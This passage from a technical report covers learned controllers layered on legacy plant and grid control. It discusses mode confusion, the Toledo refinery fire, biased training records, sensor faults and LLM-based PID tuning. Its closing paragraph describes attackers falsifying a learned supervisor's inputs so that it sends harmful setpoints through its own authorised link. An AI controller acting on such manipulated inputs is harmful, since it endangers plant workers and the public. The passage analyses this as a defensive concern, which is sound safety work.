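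The last column of the table also shows that a small change in timing would have made this sequence harmless. If the second and third attempts had each come 45 seconds later, a counter with the typical settings would never have passed two. The delay would have kept the line out of service longer if the fault had been temporary, which is why lines are reclosed quickly. Each setting was reasonable for its owner, but nobody had compared them.

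The loss raised the frequency to 60.047 Hz and the voltage to 1.07 times nominal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to bring the voltage down. Neither increase endangered the grid, but the same region lost a similar amount of load in February 2025, and a much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that about 3,800 MW moved to backup power after a fault on another 230 kV line in Virginia. Most of it left 24 seconds after the first fault, when reclosing had already produced four voltage dips. The loss of load raised the voltage, which caused more load to disconnect.

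These preliminary findings give the data centres' limited tolerance of voltage dips as the cause. They do not mention counters, although counters would fit the timing. A contributed article in POWER Magazine explains why the thresholds are so cautious: switching to battery costs a site almost nothing, while losing power to its computers is very expensive. Developers copied designs across campuses, so many sites switch to battery at the same time.

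### What NERC has required since

In its review, published in January 2025, NERC recommended that grid operators consider sensitive loads when they configure reclosing. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), after finding that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads. The alert's seven actions include collecting the settings of backup power systems, installing fault recorders, and working with data centres, where possible, to improve their ability to stay connected during voltage dips. NERC also asks grid companies to prevent losses of data-centre load after normally cleared faults, but excludes reductions that customers initiate themselves, such as those of July 2024. Companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions.

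Binding rules are close. FERC (2026), the US federal energy regulator, ordered NERC on 16 July to file reliability standards for these loads by the end of the year. NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) lists three drafts, one on interconnection and modelling data, one on operational data and communications, and one on protection coordination and disturbance monitoring. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the drafts passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October and would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

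This first set contains no minimum requirement for staying connected through a dip, but Wharton expects one to become part of a standard in 2027. On 16 November, the regional grid operator PJM submitted its own proposed rules for FERC's approval, aiming to keep data centres connected during disturbances (PJM, 2026).

### Status signals and how to use them

A learned supervisor can avoid many of these failures if the legacy layer reports its condition and the supervisor has a defined response to each report.

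| Signal from the legacy layer | What it reports | What the learned controller should do |
|---|---|---|
| Applied output, such as valve position or measured flow | What the plant received | Base the next move and any stored history on this value, not on the last command |
| Limit flag with a direction | The valve cannot open further, or cannot close further | Stop moves towards the limit; keep moves away from it |
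| Selected controller at each override | Which limit governs the valve | Stop raising or lowering the blocked setpoint; relieve the limit by another route only if training covered it |
| Loop mode | Whether the loop accepts remote setpoints | Follow the present value without acting, so that command can return without a jump |
| Working setpoint | The target after any ramp or clamp | Calculate the next change from this value |
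| Computed output before the limit | How far the loop has wound up | Use it as an input |
| Hold, interlock or trip, with its cause | Fixed logic has taken command | Hand over to the fallback; resume only after an operator's reset, with memory restarted from present values |
| Counters and timers | How close a latch is to acting | Allow for a different response to the next event |
| Time stamp and signal quality | Whether the other reports are current | Stop making changes if they are out of date |

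The limit flag needs to include direction. In the windup example, lowering the setpoint would help, but a supervisor that stopped acting whenever the valve was saturated could not do it.

Sampling can miss a short event. A supervisor that reads the plant every five minutes will miss a 90-second override that falls between two readings, and one that polls every few seconds cannot reliably catch a 58-millisecond dip. The legacy layer therefore has to record such events and send up a summary, such as the time spent under override since the last reading or the current value of a counter.

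An override flag also has to vary during training. If it is zero in every training example, the network weights attached to it never receive a correction, because the correction to a weight is proportional to its input. Those weights keep their random starting values, apart from any shrinkage due to weight decay. When the flag first changes to one in the plant, it pushes the policy's action in an arbitrary direction. Adding the flag to the policy's inputs without simulating overrides could therefore make the controller worse.

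Many of the cases in the table do not need a learned response. Fixed code around the policy can block moves towards a limit or suspend the policy during a trip, and engineers can test that code exhaustively. However, any code that replaces a proposed action can also cause failures. The policy still has to receive the action that the plant applied, or its memory will gradually diverge from what happened.

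Some of these signals may belong to another company. In the 2024 event, the counters belonged to the data centres, and the grid operators had not anticipated the loss. NERC's alert tells grid planners to collect settings that would show that a site moves to backup power after three dips, but a live signal would be needed to show that the site has already counted two.

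## Mode confusion between operators, legacy logic and learned controllers

Operators can lose track of what is commanding a loop, just as a supervisory controller can. An operator who enters a new reflux setpoint expects the valve to respond, but nothing happens if the loop is in manual. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as an action that would suit one configuration of a device but is taken while the device is in another. Mode confusion is the misunderstanding behind such errors. The chapter attributes mode errors to both the user, who has lost track of the configuration, and the system, which responds differently to the same input depending on its mode.

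Much of the research comes from aviation. In work for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied pilots' experience with the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route, and ran an experiment on how well pilots understood it. One of their papers is titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* dates the first reports of mode errors on modern flight decks to the late 1980s. Poor feedback and inadequate mental models of the automation were among the main causes.

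*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* attributes mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding what it does, and predicting what comes next. All three can occur on the distillation column. An operator may think the reflux loop is in automatic when it is in manual. Another may know that the loop takes its setpoint from a supervisory computer, but not that the computer will overwrite any value the operator types. A third may not foresee that the loop will return to the computer's setpoint as soon as an override clears.

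### Loop modes and their combinations

| Mode | Who chooses the setpoint | Who moves the valve | Effect of a setpoint sent by a supervisory controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nobody; the loop does not use one | The operator | None |
| Automatic | The operator | The PID loop | None |
| Cascade | The outer loop | The PID loop | None, unless it goes to the outer loop |
| Remote setpoint | The supervisory controller | The PID loop | The loop follows it |

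Mode names differ between vendors, and some systems treat cascade and remote setpoint as one mode. Overrides and interlocks can also take control of the valve from the operator or controller that the mode puts in charge.

Ten loops with four modes each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, mode combinations, and testing each one for a minute would take about two years. The practical problem is smaller, because many combinations are equivalent, procedures rule out others, and a hazardous one may involve only two or three loops. Ten loops form 45 pairs with 16 combinations each, for a total of 720 cases, and 120 groups of three with 64 combinations each, for a total of 7,680.

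Leveson and Palmer (1997) proposed a way to look for software features that contribute to operator mistakes before operators encounter them. Engineers write a formal but readable model of the software's external behavior, then search it with analysis tools. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues attribute many of these mistakes to designers who concentrate on mapping inputs to outputs and on the computer's internal details.

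### The Toledo refinery fire of 2022

On 20 September 2022, a cloud of naphtha vapour caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and killed two brothers who worked there. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the accident to a valve in manual mode almost 24 hours earlier. The report describes conventional controls and human decisions, but no learned controller.

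Naphtha is a light, flammable liquid. At Toledo it left the top of the crude oil tower as vapour, condensed, and collected in an overhead drum above a layer of water. From there it went to a hydrotreater for further processing and to a gas plant, where it absorbed sulphur compounds from refinery gas in another tower. The treated gas then flowed to a fuel gas drum, which supplied the furnaces and boilers and normally contained no naphtha.

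On the evening of 19 September, an operator in the control room partly closed the valve that let water out of the overhead drum, to send more water to another unit. The valve was in manual, so it did not reopen as the water rose. Shortly before midnight the level reading reached 69 per cent and stopped rising. The refinery had replaced the gauge earlier that year. Water spilled into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 100 per cent on the old gauge but at 69 per cent on the new one, and nobody had told the operators. Water was now running into the naphtha, but the steady reading made the level look settled.

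Each level loop downstream protected its own vessel by passing the surge to the next one. Water backed up into the gas plant's tower and cooled it, so less vapour rose and liquid fell from the trays to the bottom. The tower's level loop opened its valve and sent the excess to the hydrotreater's feed drum. The drum's level loop then opened its valve to as much as 56 per cent, compared with the usual 30 to 40. This raised the pressure in the hydrotreater's heat exchangers, and a relief valve opened at about 3:20 a.m. After another surge that morning, a second relief valve opened and shut so violently that a drain pipe broke off, and the refinery shut down the hydrotreater.

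Operators then put the gas plant "in bypass" by stopping its naphtha feed and fully opening a line that carried gas around it. But they left the tower's gas inlet open, and this left an open path from the tower through the bypass line to the fuel gas drum. Early in the afternoon, an operator also shut the valve at the bottom of the tower, but the night shift did not know it was shut.

Naphtha from the overhead drum could now go only to storage, and from 1:37 p.m. the control valve to storage was fully open. Soon after the night shift arrived, an operator cut off the light crude oil, about 32 per cent of the tower's feed, to reduce the amount of naphtha. A pump on the heavy crude line automatically sped up to restore the total feed, so the tower received the same quantity of much heavier oil. The reported figures imply a total feed of about 81,000 barrels a day, which would have dropped to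 about 55,000 without the pump's response. The tower's temperatures rose rapidly, volatile material boiled off, and the level in the overhead drum climbed from 47 to 89 per cent in about five minutes.

At 5:41 p.m. the operators opened the naphtha valve to the gas plant. They meant to store the surplus in the hydrotreater's feed drum, which was only about a third full, but the shut valve at the bottom of the tower blocked the flow. The naphtha filled the tower, overflowed into the bypass line and began to enter the fuel gas drum at 6:09 p.m. Other workers at the drum thought they were draining a mixture of water and amine, a treatment chemical, and the two brothers may have thought so too. They opened the drum and released the liquid onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m. The naphtha valve stayed open until 7:04.

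### Stated causes and the control-interaction reading

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board identifies the cause as the release that occurred when operators opened valves and removed a flange on a pressurised drum. The contributing factors it lists are weak safeguards against overflow, the failure to shut down or to circulate oil without fresh feed, ineffective policies for abnormal situations, too many alarms, and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. It does not list mode confusion. The refinery had a warning in November 2019, when naphtha took the same route to the fuel gas drum, but operators closed the valve before the naphtha reached the furnaces.

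The decision at 5:41 p.m. nevertheless closely fits the definition of a mode error. Sending naphtha to the gas plant would have been appropriate if the plant had had an open outlet and no open path to the fuel gas drum. The operators knew the plant was down, since one of them recalled thinking, "Even though it's down, we can store the feed in there", but they were wrong about how liquid would flow in that mode.

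Mode confusion accounts for one decisive step in an accident that had many other causes. It fits the other steps less well. The investigators do not say whether the operator who cut the light crude expected the pump to replace it. The operator who adjusted the water valve did so deliberately, and the changed gauge explains the overflow better than a misunderstanding about manual mode. The level loops worked as designed. A better handover about the shut valve might not have prevented the overflow either. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that the tower would probably have overflowed more slowly with the bottom valve open, as it did in 2019.

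### A robot that was waiting

A stationary machine may be switched off, or it may be in automatic mode and waiting for a condition, in which case it can restart and kill someone nearby. On 18 June 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. According to *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), a release from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, Regina Elsea and three co-workers entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed Elsea, who was 20. The agency does not describe the robot's controls as learned.

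An account on Portside adds that the team had called maintenance and nobody came. After several minutes Elsea went in with a tool, and the robot started moving again after whatever she did to it. Neither account identifies the signal that restarted it, but the usual logic of an automatic cell makes such a restart easy to understand. In simplified form:

start = automatic AND part in place AND no fault

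If a jammed part or a blocked sensor makes one condition false, the robot waits. Clearing the jam makes the condition true, which starts the robot without a separate command.

| State | What keeps the machine still | What can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | An unmet condition in the program | Anything that makes the condition true |
| Stopped by an entry sensor or gate | An interlock | A reset, possibly by someone who cannot see inside |
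| Locked out | A power switch with the worker's own lock on it | The worker removes the lock and somebody restores power |

Ajin had lockout procedures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports that in the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without locking out at least five times in front of their supervisors, and supervisors did so twice. The company pleaded guilty to a wilful violation and had to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution. In a separate case, a judge upheld most of OSHA's citations, with more than $1.3 million in penalties, according to the agency's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023).

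Based on these findings, the Ajin case was primarily a failure to enforce lockout. Mode confusion may have contributed, but the findings do not establish what Elsea believed about the robot. Lockout would have protected her either way, because it does not depend on anyone's understanding of the program.

An interlock alone gives less protection. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old worker in December 2024. Entry sensors stopped the robot when he went in to clean a sensor, but a co-worker who did not know he was inside reset the robot from the control panel.

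A learned controller can also be in a waiting state, for example when an override takes control of the steam valve and the controller suspends its setpoints until the override clears. The trend on the screen is then flat, as it would be if the controller were switched off. A technician who opens the valve's bypass for a repair may clear the override and bring the controller back into command during the work. Requiring an operator's reset prevents this automatic return, but the 2024 death is a reminder that whoever presses the button also needs to know who is working on the equipment.

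### What a learned layer adds

A learned controller adds its own modes: off, advising, in command, restricted by a gate, or suspended. If each of the ten loops can take its setpoint from either the existing supervisor or the learned controller, each loop has five modes, and together they have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations, about nine times as many as before.

The same number on a screen can have two meanings. At Yokkaichi, for example, the learned controller's valve settings were recommendations for the first six months and commands after that. An operator returning from leave after such a change could mistake a command for a recommendation and not realize that the valve had already moved.

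Operators may also find the controller's actions hard to interpret. With a single PID loop, an operator can compare the measurement with the setpoint and see why the valve is opening. A policy with dozens of inputs may open the same valve for any of several reasons or a combination of them. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned to ask whether they could stop the controller had this difficulty. Operators who stop every unfamiliar move lose much of the controller's benefit, but those who get used to such moves are more likely to miss a faulty one. MPC also coordinates many valves in ways that puzzle people, but it can display its predictions and the limits that constrain it.

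A policy may also keep sending setpoints to a loop that an operator has put in manual. The danger is greatest when the policy has learned to move two loops together. Suppose that on the column, 1 tonne an hour more reflux lowers the impurity in the top product by 0.4 percentage points, while 1 tonne an hour more steam raises it by 0.3 but purifies the bottom product. For each point of excess impurity at the top, the policy adds 2 tonnes an hour of both. The top impurity should then change by

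2 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.2 points

With the reflux loop in manual, only the extra steam arrives, and the change is

2 × 0.3 = +0.6 points

The excess grows from 1 point to 1.6, the policy adds still more steam, and the excess reaches 2.56. The error should have shrunk by a fifth at each step, but the policy's correction now increases it by 60 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and ignore delays and limits, but the reversal requires only a policy that relies on one move to offset the side effect of another. The operator who chose manual to steady the column would see it getting worse, even though nothing is wrong in the loop under manual control.

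When a loop is in manual, MPC can remove it from the available moves and recalculate with the rest, much as it does when a valve saturates. A learned policy again needs either training on such cases or fixed logic that suspends the other half of a joint move when one loop is in manual.

### Takeover under load

When automation reaches its limits, the operators who take over may face the hardest conditions the plant has produced. The evidence of operator workload from Toledo is unusually detailed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board used the alarm log from the console that covered the crude tower, the gas plant and the fuel gas drum to count alarms in ten-minute blocks. It then compared the counts with industry guidance, which puts the most a person can handle at about 10 alarms in ten minutes.

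| Period | Alarms |
|---|---|
| 19 September, average | 9.46 an hour |
| 20 September, average | 254.5 an hour |
| 20 September, 6:50 a.m. to 6:49 p.m. | 3,712 in total |
| Night shift before the fire | 24 to 281 every ten minutes |
| 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. | 765 in total, from 203 different alarm points |

The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., but a board operator did not radio the workers outside until six or seven minutes later, after dozens of other alarms. One operator remembered that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in". The most frequent alarm was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, the path the naphtha was taking. At one point it sounded 22 times in a minute, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

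They also concluded that suppressing repeats would have made the flood more manageable. The log only partly supports this. If each of the 203 points had sounded once between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m., the rate would still have been 27 alarms every ten minutes. Two operators were sharing the console, which normally had one, and each would still have had more than the recommended maximum. Reducing the load further would have required either an earlier shutdown or logic that hides the alarms expected to follow an upset.

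Lack of practice made the task harder. The operator normally assigned to the console that night had worked alone in the control room for less than a month. The second operator had six years' experience, but the coordinator in charge said he had never seen the refinery run in that configuration. Operators often qualified for the crude unit with little or no experience of upsets, and the refinery had no simulator for that unit. Training and staffing caused these gaps, not automation taking over the work.

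A learned controller could create a similar gap in a well-trained crew. At their old rate of one adjustment every 15 minutes, the Yokkaichi operators would have made about 3,400 adjustments during the 35-day trial, but the controller did the work instead. After several years, new operators may never have run such a column by hand, while experienced ones may remember how it behaved before the controller was installed.

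Regular manual operation is one remedy. If operators at a plant with a 40 per cent steam saving ran the column by hand for one shift in twenty, the average saving would drop to 38 per cent. With four crews on 12-hour shifts, each crew would practise once every 40 days, but mostly in calm conditions. A simulator can add the saturated valves, false readings and loops in unexpected modes that operators are more likely to meet when they have to take over.

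Inexperience, alarms and a confusing plant configuration occurred together at Toledo, so their effects cannot be separated using the log. A simulator trial could separate them by giving the same upset to operators with and without recent manual practice, varying the number of alarms, and recording how long operators took to find its source and which loops they believed they controlled.

### Ownership, display and handover

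Leveson and Palmer list three uses for a mode analysis: redesigning the automation, changing training and procedures, and improving the operator's display. When a learned controller is layered onto legacy logic, the most basic redesign is to give each setpoint a single owner. Suppose an MPC writes a reflux setpoint of 22 tonnes an hour every minute, while a learned controller writes 18 every five minutes. If the loop accepts the latest value, the target drops to 18 once every five minutes and returns to 22 within a minute. A flow loop that settles in ten seconds will follow both changes. With a single owner, the loop rejects the other controller's value and reports the rejection, which lets that controller stop calculating as if its setpoint were in effect.

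Giving each part of the process a clear owner does not stop the parts from affecting each other. At Toledo, the heavy crude pump would still have restored the total feed even if the pump and the light crude flow had each had an undisputed owner. The operator also needed to see that the total feed was under automatic control and what would happen after a cut in flow.

A useful display therefore shows who or what commands each valve, since when, and what event would change that. It should determine a unit's state from valve positions rather than a label. "In bypass" would appear only if the valves had isolated the gas plant, and otherwise the screen would show the open path. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also recommends a display that compares the flow into a unit with the flow out. On the evening of the fire, the meter on the naphtha line to the gas plant was at the top of its range, 18,700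 barrels a day, while the tower's bottom outlet was shut. Such a display would have shown liquid building up at 13 barrels a minute or more, about half an hour before the liquid reached the fuel gas drum.

Handover should take effect only when the new owner confirms it. For a planned change, this could work as follows:

1. The present owner offers the loop, with its current setpoint, its valve position and any active limit.
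2. The operator or the other controller accepts.
3. The control system carries out a bumpless transfer.
4. The former owner acknowledges that it has stopped writing.

The old owner stays in command until the second step, with two exceptions. Safety trips have to act at once. A learned controller that fails may be unable to hold the loop while an operator reads a message, so command should go to a fixed fallback. The operator should receive one notice for the whole group of loops, because a separate confirmation request for each loop would add to the operator's workload when it is heaviest.

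Shift changes need the same discipline. On the afternoon of the fire, managers and engineers at Toledo discussed shutting down the crude unit or circulating its oil without fresh feed. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it, and nothing the night operators told investigators suggests they knew of these options. In a plant with a learned controller, a handover list would include the controller's mode, the loops it controls, the loops someone has removed from its control and the condition under which it will resume control.

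Some protection should work even when everyone is mistaken about the modes. In 2016, while designing the gas plant, the refinery's team deleted an interlock that would have shut the naphtha valve when the level in the tower was high. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that such an interlock would have stopped the overflow automatically. It would not have solved the operators' original problem, which was that the overhead drum was filling quickly and could trip a compressor. But tripping the compressor and the unit that depended on it would have been much less dangerous than letting naphtha into the fuel gas system.

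## Misleading data: training records, faulty sensors and manipulated inputs

Engineers train a learned controller on plant records, and it then acts on live readings. The records may reflect the legacy controller's behavior as much as the plant's. A live reading can be wrong and still look ordinary, as happened with the replaced level gauge at Toledo.

### How feedback reverses a relationship

Take a process without delay, in which a valve signal u and a disturbance v determine a measurement y. All three are deviations from their normal values:

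y = 2u + v

Opening the valve by 1 raises the measurement by 2. The existing controller tries to hold y at zero with the rule u = −0.5y. Substituting this rule into the first equation gives

y = v/2 and u = −v/4

The controller halves the effect of every disturbance. A disturbance of 4 produces the record u = −1, y = 2, and a disturbance of −8 produces u = 2, y = −4. Every recorded point lies on the line y = −2u, so a straight-line fit finds a gain of −2 where the true gain is +2. The sign is wrong because the controller opens the valve when the measurement is low, so the records pair open valves with low measurements.

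More records of the same kind only add points to the same line. The wrong model also passes the usual test of predicting held-out records, because the same controller produced those too. The error appears when a new controller takes over. With y at 2, a controller that relies on the fitted gain opens the valve by 1 to bring y down to zero, but y rises to 4. The controller then opens the valve by another 2, and y rises to 8.

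No analysis can recover the true gain from these records, because for any proposed gain g, a disturbance equal to −(2 + g)·u would explain every point. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), which concerns models of electricity demand, shows more generally that identification is not feasible when the reference signal never changes and the feedback is a constant gain. A controller with more complicated dynamics can make it feasible.

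Real loops are usually less extreme than this example. Their delays, PID controllers and occasional setpoint changes leave some usable information in the records, but a careless fit can still produce a wrong model. In *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, Enqvist fits models to 10,000 samples from a simple process under proportional-integral control with a changing setpoint. A model with the correct process structure but a simplified description of the disturbance was biased, while one that also described the disturbance correctly was accurate. Neural networks have the same weakness. According to *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), fitting a model directly to inputs and outputs recorded under feedback can miss the true process even with infinite data.

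The damage depends on how the learned controller uses the records. If engineers fit a simulator to the records and get the gain wrong, a policy trained in that simulator inherits the error. In this example, the records contain only one action for each measurement, so a policy that learns directly from them has no evidence about any alternative. A policy that imitates the old controller learns u = −0.5y correctly but performs no better than the old controller.

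MPC has the same problem, which is one reason engineers run plant tests for it. With learned control, they may be tempted to skip these tests because the plant archive already holds years of data.

### Test moves and what they cost

The cure is to add a known test signal r to the controller's output:

u = −0.5y + r

The plant then responds with y = r + v/2 and u = r/2 − v/4. Fitting y against u still gives a biased answer because u still depends partly on the disturbance v. The engineer has to use r as well. A test move of r = 1 changes y by 1 and u by 0.5 on average, and dividing the change in y by the change in u gives the true gain of 2.

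This works because the test signal is unrelated to the disturbance. Statisticians call such a signal an instrumental variable. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal this way to remove the bias that feedback causes.

Test moves disturb the product. The table applies the example to a plant that yields one independent sample every ten minutes. It gives the size of the random test moves as a multiple of the typical disturbance (both measured as standard deviations) and the time needed to estimate the gain with a standard error of 0.1.

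| Size of test moves | Gain from the naive fit | Time needed when the fit uses r | Extra variation in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | No length of time is enough | None |
| 0.1 | −1.85 | 278 days | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 11 days | 41% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.8 days | 124% |
| 2 | 1.76 | 17 hours | 312% |

Halving the size of the test moves quadruples the length of the test. Small moves barely affect the product, but over 278 days a heat exchanger may foul or a catalyst may age, so the gain may change during the test. A test with large moves finishes overnight but may put product out of specification or push the plant into an override.

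An engineer who knows the existing controller exactly can also calculate the process gain from the response of y to r. In the example, y moves by 1 for each unit of r and the controller's gain is 0.5, so the process gain is 1/(1 − 0.5 × 1) = 2. If the documents wrongly give the controller's gain as 0.4, the calculated process gain is 1.67. Enqvist warns that any error in the description of the controller, including unmodelled saturation and anti-windup, reduces accuracy. The first method is safer for an old loop that nobody can fully explain, because it needs no knowledge of the controller.

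*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) extends the backward method to neural models. In a nonlinear process, the disturbance also travels round the loop and mixes with the response to the test signal, so the method relies on a first-order approximation. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) makes the related point that an engineer can identify two parameters of a simple process in open loop, and can also do so in closed loop if the controller's gain is known and the setpoint or a disturbance changes.

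### Operators as a hidden cause

Operators often act on information that never enters the archive. Suppose a colleague upstream phones to warn that a feed that is harder to separate is heading for the distillation column. The operator raises the steam in advance, and product purity stays the same. The archive shows a costly increase in steam with no apparent effect on purity.

In the notation of the example, an operator who knows v in advance and sets u = −0.5v holds y at exactly zero. A fit to those records gives the valve a gain of zero. With a less complete correction, u = −0.4v, the fitted gain is −0.5, so the valve's apparent effect shrinks as the operator's correction improves. A policy rewarded for saving steam could learn from such records that cutting the steam does not affect the product, and the product would go off specification the next time a difficult feed arrived.

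Recording each loop's mode shows when a person was moving the valve and when a controller was, but not the reason for each move. Adding a random test signal r to the operator's chosen setting helps here too, because r is unrelated to anything the operator knows. The response of y to r therefore still gives the true gain of 2.

### Trips and start-ups that the records omit

Rare events are missing from training records partly because the records cover too short a period. If a certain trip happens once in five years on average, a two-year archive has a 67 per cent chance of containing none. Engineers also tend to delete shutdowns and start-ups before training because the readings look abnormal. If an interlock always stops a column at a certain pressure, the records will also contain almost nothing about the column's behaviour above that pressure.

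The way training code treats the end of a record can make this worse. Suppose a reinforcement learning policy minimises a penalty of 1 unit per minute of normal running, so a full day totals 1,440. If a trip ends the record after ten minutes with no further penalty, that run totals 10, and the policy learns that trips carry a low penalty. The designer has to add a penalty for the lost production and the restart.

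A simulator can supply the missing events. Bloor and colleagues list reactor start-up among the problems researchers have tackled with reinforcement learning. They also call the cost of acquiring data a significant obstacle in batch processes. As a remedy, their survey describes training a policy first on an approximate model and then on the real process. But a simulator fitted only to normal operation provides no better evidence about a trip than the records used to fit it.

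Records also go out of date. *A practical method for maintaining the validity of hybrid AI process models* tested a 2024 model of a plant that scrubs coke oven gas and recovers light oil. The model's error on data from 2021 reached 37.55 per cent, but adjusting parameters that describe the equipment reduced it to 3.77 per cent without retraining. Much of the error therefore came from changes in the equipment. Records spanning several years would mix data from before and after such changes unless somebody labelled them.

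### Faulty measurements in service

Many control systems attach a validity flag to each measurement, marking it good, uncertain or bad. Engineers can set a loop to hold its last output, or to drop to manual, when the flag turns bad. A learned controller may receive its inputs by another route, such as the data archive, and that route may carry the number without the flag.

Suppose the reflux meter fails and its reading freezes at 18 tonnes an hour, against a setpoint of 20. A PID loop that ignores the flag keeps integrating a constant error. With the tuning used earlier, it adds 2 per cent of valve opening every ten seconds and goes from 40 per cent to fully open in five minutes, whereas a loop that uses the flag holds the valve still. A learned supervisor that receives the reading without the flag may adjust the steam to correct a reflux shortage that does not exist.

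Other faults leave the flag at good:

- **Clipping.** A meter at the top of its range gives the same reading however much further the flow rises.
- **Drift.** The reading moves slowly away from the true value. Integral action then hides the fault, because the loop keeps the reading at its setpoint. A temperature sensor that reads 3 degrees high leaves the column 3 degrees too cold, with a flat trend on the screen.
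- **Recalibration.** A technician corrects a drifted analyser, and the reading drops by three points in a minute although the product has not changed. A PID loop treats this as a disturbance and brings the product back to the right value. A policy with memory may respond as it would to a real upset, and its training records attach two different meanings to the same reading.

These faults are hard to notice. In *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, Zong, Jia and He (2026) warn that biased, delayed or stale measurements can look plausible, and that predictions based on them can fail before the forecasting model becomes the main limitation. According to *From Detection to Action* (2026), which proposes language-model agents for fault recovery, the symptoms of process faults are often subtle and vary with the state of the plant.

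Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adaptive Sensor Fault-Tolerant Control for Distributed Parameter Systems* that sensor drift can make a system unstable as well as inaccurate. In a linear loop, a slowly growing offset only moves the operating point. The offset becomes dangerous when the process responds differently at the new point, as in the simulated reactor where extra heat eventually destroyed the product.

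For a single PID loop with integral action, the lasting error in the product equals the error in the sensor, so an engineer can predict it. A policy with many inputs may spread one sensor's error over several valves, in proportions that depend on the state of the plant. But the other sensors also contain evidence about the true value, and a policy can learn to use that evidence if its training included faulty sensors.

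### Language models as tuners and controllers

*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a water-tank experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which a language model failed to regulate the tank when it moved the actuator directly. When the model only adjusted the gains of a PID controller, the response improved under normal conditions, but the adjustments became irregular when the measurement drifted steadily.

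Sensor drift can mislead a tuner even when its tuning logic is sound. Suppose the ten-minute-delay process is again under an integral controller, with a gain k of 0.10 per minute, and its sensor drifts upwards by 0.2 per cent a minute, a rate chosen to be fast. The controller lowers the real value at the same rate, and the reading settles 0.2/0.10 = 2 per cent above the setpoint. A tuner that requires an error below 1 per cent has to raise the gain above 0.20, but this loop becomes unstable at about 0.157, so no stable gain meets the requirement. The tuner may go on searching for one, although the fault is in the sensor. Drift can produce irregular adjustments in this way, though those in Wen's tank may have had another cause.

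Shou and colleagues built their own tuner for simulated processes with delay. The language model receives a description of how the loop responded, a diagnosis such as "insufficient damping", and examples of good tuning. It returns three PID gains. A simulation then tests whether the response settles within 5 per cent of the setpoint, overshoots by less than 15 per cent and ends with an error below 1 per cent. If the gains fail, the model receives the results and returns new gains.

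| Model | Success at first attempt, 200 test processes |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, before training | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B after training on 40,000 simulated examples | 86.5% |
| The same, after further reinforcement learning | 94.0% |

With repeated attempts, the two large models reached 75 to 89 per cent on the simpler half of the processes and 77 to 79 per cent on the other half. Both trained versions of the small model reached 95 per cent.

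When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash examples of aggressive tuning, its gains for one process produced an overshoot of 45.78 per cent, and the simulated check rejected them. Tests on a separate set of processes also exposed a fault in the reinforcement learning. Successes fell from 109 of 200 cases after 100 training steps to 38 after 800, so the researchers kept the earlier version.

None of these figures measures resistance to bad data, because the benchmark left out measurement noise and actuator limits. Shou and colleagues say the benchmark does not establish readiness for a plant. In service, if the check takes its evidence from a drifting sensor, it will approve gains that suit the false reading.

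Direct control by language models has worked better in other experiments. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) reports that prompting alone gave viable control of the air temperature around a living plant, using a fan and a heater. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) found performance similar to PID on a small laboratory rig with two heaters. But first trials on that rig had variable response times and poor reproducibility, and the emulated version paused for a fixed 30 seconds to let the model answer, whereas a real process keeps changing while the model computes. Together with the water tank results, these findings suggest that success depends heavily on the process and the set-up, but they provide little evidence about faulty sensors.

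### Manipulated inputs

An attacker who cannot write to a controller may still influence it by altering what it reads. This applies to any feedback loop, but a learned supervisor can give the attacker more inputs to alter. A flow loop usually reads one meter wired to the same control system, while a supervisor may also read electricity prices, weather forecasts and laboratory results, some of them from less protected networks. If one of these inputs is false, the supervisor may send a harmful setpoint through its own authorised connection, so checking who sent the command would not detect the problem.

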